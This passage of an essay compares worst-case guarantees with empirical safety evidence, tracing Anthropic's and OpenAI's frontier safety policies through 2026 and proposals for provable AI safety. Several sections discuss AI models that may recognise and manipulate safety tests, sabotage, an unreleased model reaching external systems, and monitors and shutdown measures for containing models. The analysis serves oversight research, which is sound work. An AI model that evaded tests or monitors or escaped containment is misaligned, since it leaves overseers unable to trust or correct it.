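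Worst-case designers can't solve this problem by choosing very wide ranges. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a robot that measures its distance from a wall with sonar, which occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. Allowing for errors that large makes the sensor useless in a worst-case analysis, but if the engineer leaves them out, the robot's "guaranteed" performance is not truly guaranteed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same problem with braking, since allowing for every possible road surface can require a gap of hundreds of metres between vehicles.

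Some of the newer claims in the table, or the repairs that followed them, were weaker but more accurate. The repaired proofs in adaptive control guarantee less about the error, but they rest on assumptions engineers may be able to check. The newer car standards cover the hazard of an overlooked pedestrian, which ISO 26262 excluded, though they allow some residual risk from it. Waymo's crash statistics are not a proof, but they cover the whole car on real roads, while the proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes correct perception.

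The learned Bloom filter's weaker guarantee was no truer than the older one, which already held for every item, given suitable hash functions. Users accepted the change to save memory. Chen and colleagues favour designs that state and manage a small risk. SafeOpt with a constant of 2 is harder to defend on those grounds, because the experimenters had no valid figure for the risk they were taking.

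### The habits of control theory and AI research

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts AI research with control theory in his March 2026 lecture notes, *At least it's an ethos?* He says AI researchers build things, fix faults as they appear, and expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable, while control theorists want the mathematics first because a failure can be catastrophic. Recht thinks neither approach is satisfactory, and that optimal control, the theory underlying reinforcement learning, gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor".

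His main example dates from 1978. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard method for designing a controller that balances error against effort. If the controller can measure the machine's complete state, the loop stays stable however far its gain rises above the designed value. Most machines measure only part of their state, so engineers add a program that estimates the rest. John Doyle asked what stability margins this combination guarantees, and the full abstract of his paper is "There are none." With one choice of settings in Doyle's example, the loop becomes unstable if the gain is just over 1% higher than designed. Doyle fully specified the controller, the estimator and the machine, so this guarantee disappeared without any learned component.

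Recht's contrast is broad, and some cases don't fit it. The computer scientists who proposed learned Bloom filters said from the start what the filters could not guarantee, while control theorists proved that adaptive controllers were stable by assuming knowledge of the plant that no engineer has.

Recht concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, rather than mathematical rigour. The X-15's adaptive controller went through extensive simulation and flight testing, but according to NASA's later analysis, simulation alone might have missed an oscillation that a pencil-and-paper method explains.

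## Frontier AI developers and the move from conditions to risk reports

Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe. Engineers can verify that small changes to one input leave a network's answer unchanged, but no one can formally specify everything a general-purpose model should do or refuse. The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, therefore had no worst-case guarantee to give up. They have made public commitments about their own conduct, such as which dangers they will test for and when they will stop. A company can weaken such a commitment by turning a condition into an aim. The commitment can also weaken without a change in wording, if the evidence that a model meets the condition becomes less conclusive.

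### Anthropic's conditions of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

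Each level came with conditions for storing a model and for releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the conditions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement to the British government, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The commitment was in effect a rule that, for every model Anthropic trained, it would first put the safeguards for that model's level in place. The rule governed the company's behaviour, and it protected the public only if the tests detected dangerous abilities and the safeguards worked. Anthropic did not claim to have proved either. It wrote that higher levels might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which was "generally not possible today". It also left ASL-4 and above undefined, so its promise to pause covered levels for which it had not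 written requirements.

Anthropic specified in a footnote that it measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It therefore could not justify a catastrophic risk from its own models by pointing out that other companies' models posed one too.

### Looser tests and a stricter default

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and reviewed the policy's first year. It admitted several lapses on its page of policy updates, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, out of some tests. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required between current models and a danger threshold.

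That buffer resembled the margins that mechanical designers use. The new version replaced it with informal estimates, because the science of testing models was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It stopped specifying the tests in advance and would instead have to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

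This last change put the burden of proof on the company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) errs on the side of caution, as a sound verifier does. If the argument failed, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to some models as a precaution, without having established that the models needed them. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to develop these classifiers and reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost. This is the company's own assessment, but it is some evidence that a written condition changed what the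 company built.

Anthropic had also narrowed its conditions shortly beforehand. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this type of commitment on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get unguarded use by tricking the model than by stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but the security standard Anthropic met in May covered fewer threats than the one in force at the start of that month.

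### Thresholds that tests could not settle

One threshold in the 2025 policy, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

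On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Some months earlier, it had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

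Treating Opus 4.6 as over the threshold would probably not have stopped its release. Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 safeguards, and the sabotage report covered much the same risk as an affirmative case would have. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was a more serious obstacle because it required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to protect a model from theft by states. Anthropic expected that the threshold might require even stronger security.

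A similar problem had arisen in biology. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish, whereas an aircraft maker can finish testing a design before selling it.

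### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals. The table compares the older wording with that of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

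| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | On the safeguards recommended for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Other companies' models | 2023: their risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |
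| Doubt about a threshold | 2025: "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | On automated research: "We will consider this threshold to be met if we determine" that one of two tests is satisfied |
| Tolerable risk | 2025: safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Reasoning on whether risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world" |
| Status of the plans | 2023, on the ASL-3 measures: "difficult, binding constraints" | On the roadmap: "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

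Anthropic has kept some conditions. It still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known types of chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

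Neither promise applies in the situation that worries Anthropic most, when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Both promises also depend on evidence about competitors' private work, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. Uncertainty about a model triggered stricter safeguards under the 2025 policy, whereas uncertainty about competitors can mean that Anthropic has no duty to delay under the new one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

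The meaning of "catastrophic" has shifted as well. In 2023 Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The 2026 text refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The practical effect may be small, because the thresholds for particular weapons have their own descriptions of harm. Still, statements about "catastrophic risk" from the two years may not cover the same events.

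### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of broken promises

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. As an example of the third, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

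These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The world could then be more dangerous than if that company had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule in anticipation. The argument depends on two claims that are hard to check: that the company's own models add little to the total risk, and that its presence at the frontier makes other companies safer. A company with a large commercial interest in continuing is poorly placed to judge either claim.

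Anthropic considered keeping its old promise and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have kept the safety terms while weakening their content, whereas rewriting the policy at least made the loss visible.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, supported the new version with reservations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. The older texts partly support that charge. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out excusing its own risks by pointing to other companies' models, but it now allows such a comparison to help justify a decision to go ahead. But it had warned from the start that it would revise the policy, including the existing levels. It also changed the conditions before reaching the levels where they would have been hardest to meet,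 so the record does not show that it broke the promise to pause while that promise was in force.

Even the 2023 promise was weaker than the word "commit" may have suggested. Anthropic wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them and could amend them. Public embarrassment was the main deterrent to changing the promise, and Anthropic changed it in 2026 despite that.

### What a risk report claims and on what evidence

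Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and promises a new one every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public. It also covers any model used only internally that poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument has five steps.

1. Describe each threat, such as an AI system sabotaging the safety tests of its successor.
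2. Present the evidence about what each model can do and how it tends to behave.
3. Describe the safeguards in place and how well they work.
4. Assess the risk that remains, for each threat and overall.
5. Explain whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk.

This is close to a safety case, and its central claim is empirical. For sabotage, the policy lists four types of evidence that a developer might combine. Tests may show that a model lacks the skill to do lasting damage unnoticed, and other tests may show that it has no tendency to deceive. Internal barriers and code review limit what it could do, and monitoring may detect sabotage as it happens. The argument can rest mainly on the first type of evidence while models are weak, but that evidence disappears as they grow more capable, and the developer then has to rely more on behavioural tests and monitoring.

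Behavioural tests assume that a model acts in use as it does under test. This assumption can fail for a pedestrian detector if the streets differ from the test images, but a language model, unlike the detector, may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic writes that it can't guarantee it will always meet its own standard on sabotage, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and says developers should then treat much of the key evidence as potentially manipulated. More tests of the same type would not solve this problem, since a model that recognises one test can probably recognise many.

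The evidence on misuse has a different weakness. Suppose a red team, a group hired to attack the safeguards, makes 3,000 independent attempts without success. By the rule of three, the success rate for attempts like these is probably below 0.1%. A million similar attempts by the public could still succeed up to 1,000 times. Real attackers also learn from one another and change their methods. Anthropic therefore declines to make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers".

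Risk Reports improve on the older policy in one respect. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case on misaligned goals only once a model crossed the research threshold. It must now explain its reasoning about all its public models at scheduled intervals, and acknowledge when it considers a risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small compared with that of other companies' models. If that comparison is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the argument is good enough. The policy sets no level of risk at which they must refuse approval.

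### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and most of the changes were small. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause development even when no rule requires it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

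The threshold for automated research changed the most. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could do the work of one entry-level researcher. Under the new policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Version 3.1 specified that acceleration is dramatic if the rate at which AI systems improve doubles, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

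In Version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI's help kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the second test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

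This definition is defensible, but crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable", which can activate the two promises to delay and the main requirement for outside review. The narrower definition may postpone all three. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised the definition twice in five months.

Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each time it removes something from the public version of a report. But unredacted reports now have to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. Most of its staff will still see a lightly redacted version.

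### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI, by contrast, added conditions in 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for what should happen before a frontier training run starts or continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation first, ideally a full safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

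A safety case for training is also difficult because the product does not exist yet. Safety cases normally concern deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). An aircraft maker can describe the aircraft and the routes it will fly, but a model's abilities will change during the training run, so the company must keep checking whether the safety argument still holds.

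The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
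3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

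The dissenting report gives someone the job of finding weaknesses that the training team has missed or would prefer not to see. Any senior reviewer can stop a run with a veto. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule, but it requires the company to collect internal criticism of each Risk Report and pass it to the board. However, OpenAI's reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish the run, while an aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

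The value of a dissenting report also depends on how free its author is to dissent. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals and the company's communications about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, so it does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. But if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, the second step of the procedure will work less well than its written description suggests.

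That September, according to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision is better evidence than any guideline that OpenAI's standards can stop a release, but it doesn't show how strict they are, because outsiders haven't seen most of the test results.

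On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that models are trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

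This is a form of run-time assurance, and switching off a training job is a safer fallback than most aircraft have. However, the 35 seconds start with the order, so they exclude the time the monitor takes to notice a problem and any time a person takes to decide. Guaranteeing a fast shutdown gives little assurance of detection, which depends on whether the monitor can recognise misbehaviour it has not seen before.

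At the end of November, OpenAI asked the whole industry to adopt shared thresholds and to require each company to show that its safeguards work before crossing one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, argued that a company that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company can therefore stop alone for a short time, though this does not show that it could sustain a pause for a year.

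### What the law adds

Both companies' policies are voluntary, but the law now imposes some duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and providers can show that they meet those duties by following a code of practice.

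These rules make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company still decides most of what the framework requires. No regulator has set a limit for AI catastrophes like aviation's 10^-9 per hour, and nobody knows how to test a model against one.

Both companies keep the document they wrote for the law separate from their main safety policy. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California and EU rules in May, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Companies may have good reasons for this separation, since legal terms differ from their own, but it means that the public promises people know best are not necessarily the ones the law enforces. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to released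 models. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models required an outside review, although the company was running trials of the process. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

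The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report. They assess whether it contains enough information, its reasoning is sound and the redactions are reasonable, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot stop a release, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their review, which may finish after the board has seen the report. A second type of review, about once a year, checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

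Reviewers can find gaps in a report's argument by reading it, but to check whether the evidence is accurate, they have to examine the models and monitoring systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but has no veto. OpenAI's guidelines likewise call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case, according to 卜. In both cases the company grants the access, whereas the US regulator of driverless cars can order a company to report its crashes.

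### How openly the commitments changed

Anthropic was open about weakening its commitments. It published its reasons with the new policy, admitted which of its hopes had failed, and said plainly that the new goals were not binding. The people who made the engineering changes described in earlier sections rarely explained them so directly.

The details were harder to find because Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for the minor revisions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the larger rewrites 2.0 and 3.0. The changelog for 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement, which explains at length why Anthropic no longer commits to acting alone. The announcement does not discuss the loss of the 2025 rule that a model counts as over a threshold unless the company can show otherwise. Readers have to compare the two policies to notice that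 the rule is gone, even though it decided what happened when tests were inconclusive, as they increasingly were.

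## Proposals for provable guarantees on advanced AI

AI developers' risk reports and safety cases rest mainly on tests and monitoring. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that such evidence is too weak for very capable systems, partly because a system may recognise a test and behave differently. It calls for developers to supply a proof of safety, or at least a proved limit on the probability of harm. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped to write the neural network verifier Reluplex.

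### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The world model supplies most of the assumptions behind the guarantee, and the specification is the property to be proved. Reluplex had no world model, so it could prove statements about a network's scores but not about collisions.

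Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column of the table is not part of their proposal.

| Part | Level | What developers use | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–1 | No explicit model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Empirical |
| World model | 2–3 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect, which people test (2) or fully audit (3) | Probabilistic, if the models are right |
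| World model | 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Worst-case, given the physics |
| World model | 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Worst-case |
| Specification | 0–2 | Nothing, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI system interprets | Empirical at best |
| Specification | 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Worst-case |
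| Specification | 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | Worst-case about the networks' labels, empirical about the concepts |
| Specification | 5–7 | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit (5), that people write to cover safety broadly (6), or that capture everything people might want (7) | Worst-case |
| Verifier | 0 | No quantitative check | None |
| Verifier | 1–5 | Tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks that exploit the system's internal states | Empirical |
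| Verifier | 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | Empirical at any finite time |
| Verifier | 8 | Searches with a formula for how much they have left uncovered | Probabilistic |
| Verifier | 9–10 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read at level 10 | Probabilistic, or worst-case if the limit is zero |

Dalrymple and colleagues count verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees, but the weakest component limits the overall guarantee. A level 9 proof that uses a level 1 world model is a proof about a simulator, and only measurement can show that the simulator resembles the world.

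One proposal is to allow explicitly for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts one second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 92% over a day but only about 7% over 30 days. To meet aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour, ε would have to be below 3 × 10^-13. The value of ε can't be proved and has to be estimated from data or expert judgement.

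### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Laboratories use these machines to make genetic sequences to order. The specification could list forbidden sequences and give a rule for deciding whether an order matches one, and the world model would describe the machine.

The proof would show that the control software refuses every possible order that matches the list. It would assume that the list and the matching rule capture the dangerous sequences, that the hardware obeys the software, that nobody has tampered with either, and that nobody can assemble a pathogen from permitted pieces. The guarantee would not cover a new pathogen that is not on the list.

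Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI agent verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. This version requires a world model that describes how molecular structure causes disease, which is much harder to write down than a list.

### Modelling bodies and people

The ambitious version is one of the main proposals Andrew Dickson criticizes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says the biology is far beyond the state of the art. One reader objected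 that Dickson had criticized a stronger proposal than the one actually made. That objection is fair for the machine with a list, but the proposal also calls for a risk bound on any sequence.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, and it doesn't need complete data about starting conditions. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could still win matches against people. Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that useful models are possible, but the proposal also needs them to be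 sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for every one of them, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for other drivers. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. A model that allows every possible reaction to a message is sound, but it can't be used to prove that any message is safe. A narrower model is more useful, but it may leave out a harmful reaction.

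The 2024 paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a system would only need to predict the results of the plans it chose, whereas a verifier needs limits on everything that might happen, in a form that people can audit.

### Writing down what counts as harm

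Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop reflecting actual harm once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

The problem arises even in software, where engineers can know every part exactly. A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is harder to prove that the program never sends a series of seemingly harmless requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

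One reply in the 2024 paper is that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must not hit anything, even though they cannot define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This makes the specification simpler but the world model harder to build, because the model must describe how the camera and its network fail.

Other critics argue mathematically that the limits are fundamental. Young argues this about specifications in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour above some level of complexity. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, had already answered a similar objection about software by saying that engineers can design systems to be verifiable.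 A developer can also reject whatever the verifier cannot certify, which keeps the certificates true but may rule out many safe and useful actions.

### Connecting the proof to the machine

Dickson illustrates the gap between a proof and the behavior of a real machine most clearly with the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

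A customer also has no simple way to tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. If the machine is a chatbot on a distant server, the customer cannot even take it apart to check. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from logic. Its conditions for a proof to cover a deployed system include a sound verifier and a formal description that adequately matches what the developer deployed.

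Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm, and the 2024 definition supports this reply.

For the remaining gap, the 2024 paper suggests tamper-resistant hardware, approval for limited periods, and run-time assurance, in which a monitor compares observations with the world model's predictions and switches to a backup system if they disagree. The monitor checks an assumption of the proof, so a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went too far in calling such monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But run-time assurance needs a safe state to return to. A power grid's controller may have one, but nobody can recall a dangerous gene sequence after an AI system has published it.

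### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a verifier could limit the risk from an AI system when the right world model is unknown. The verifier assigns a probability to each of many theories of the world and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before the AI system acts, the verifier multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts. The theory with the largest product is both plausible and pessimistic, and the verifier uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as its upper limit on the risk.

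Three invented theories show how this works.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average predicted risk is 2.8%, so a verifier that used the average and tolerated risks of up to 5% would allow the action. The cautious verifier uses theory B, estimates the risk at up to 20%, and blocks the action. If theory C is true, however, the real risk is 90% and the 20% limit is wrong.

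Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors eventually stop if the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The true theory gains probability as data accumulate, until the limit stays at or above the true risk. The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes. For data that are not independent, they prove limits that hold with a chosen probability, and greater confidence generally requires a looser limit.

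Both results assume that the true theory is on the list from the start with a probability above zero. SafeOpt's theorem makes a comparable assumption about the function it explores. The verifier must also calculate the probabilities, which is usually impossible exactly, so a neural network would probably have to estimate them. The monitor would then be a learned component too, and its errors would weaken the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues say that these estimates and a source of data about harm remain problems for later work.

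### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

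ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later cancelled a second round of work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally powerful model without one.

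Ammann now directs the programme. Its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives his view that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on general tools for verification and on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

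The original programme sought proofs that an AI system's actions would be safe in the world, while most of the new work seeks narrower proofs that particular software and hardware will resist attack. ARIA announced this change and gave its reasons. The new goal is more realistic because a program is already a formal object, and proofs about it need much less of a world model. Even complete success would not protect against deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), estimates that the attacks within its scope cause 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

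### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to require a great deal of expert labor. Experts needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code. Checking a finished proof takes little effort, and a small trusted program can do it regardless of who or what found the proof, so people can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust.

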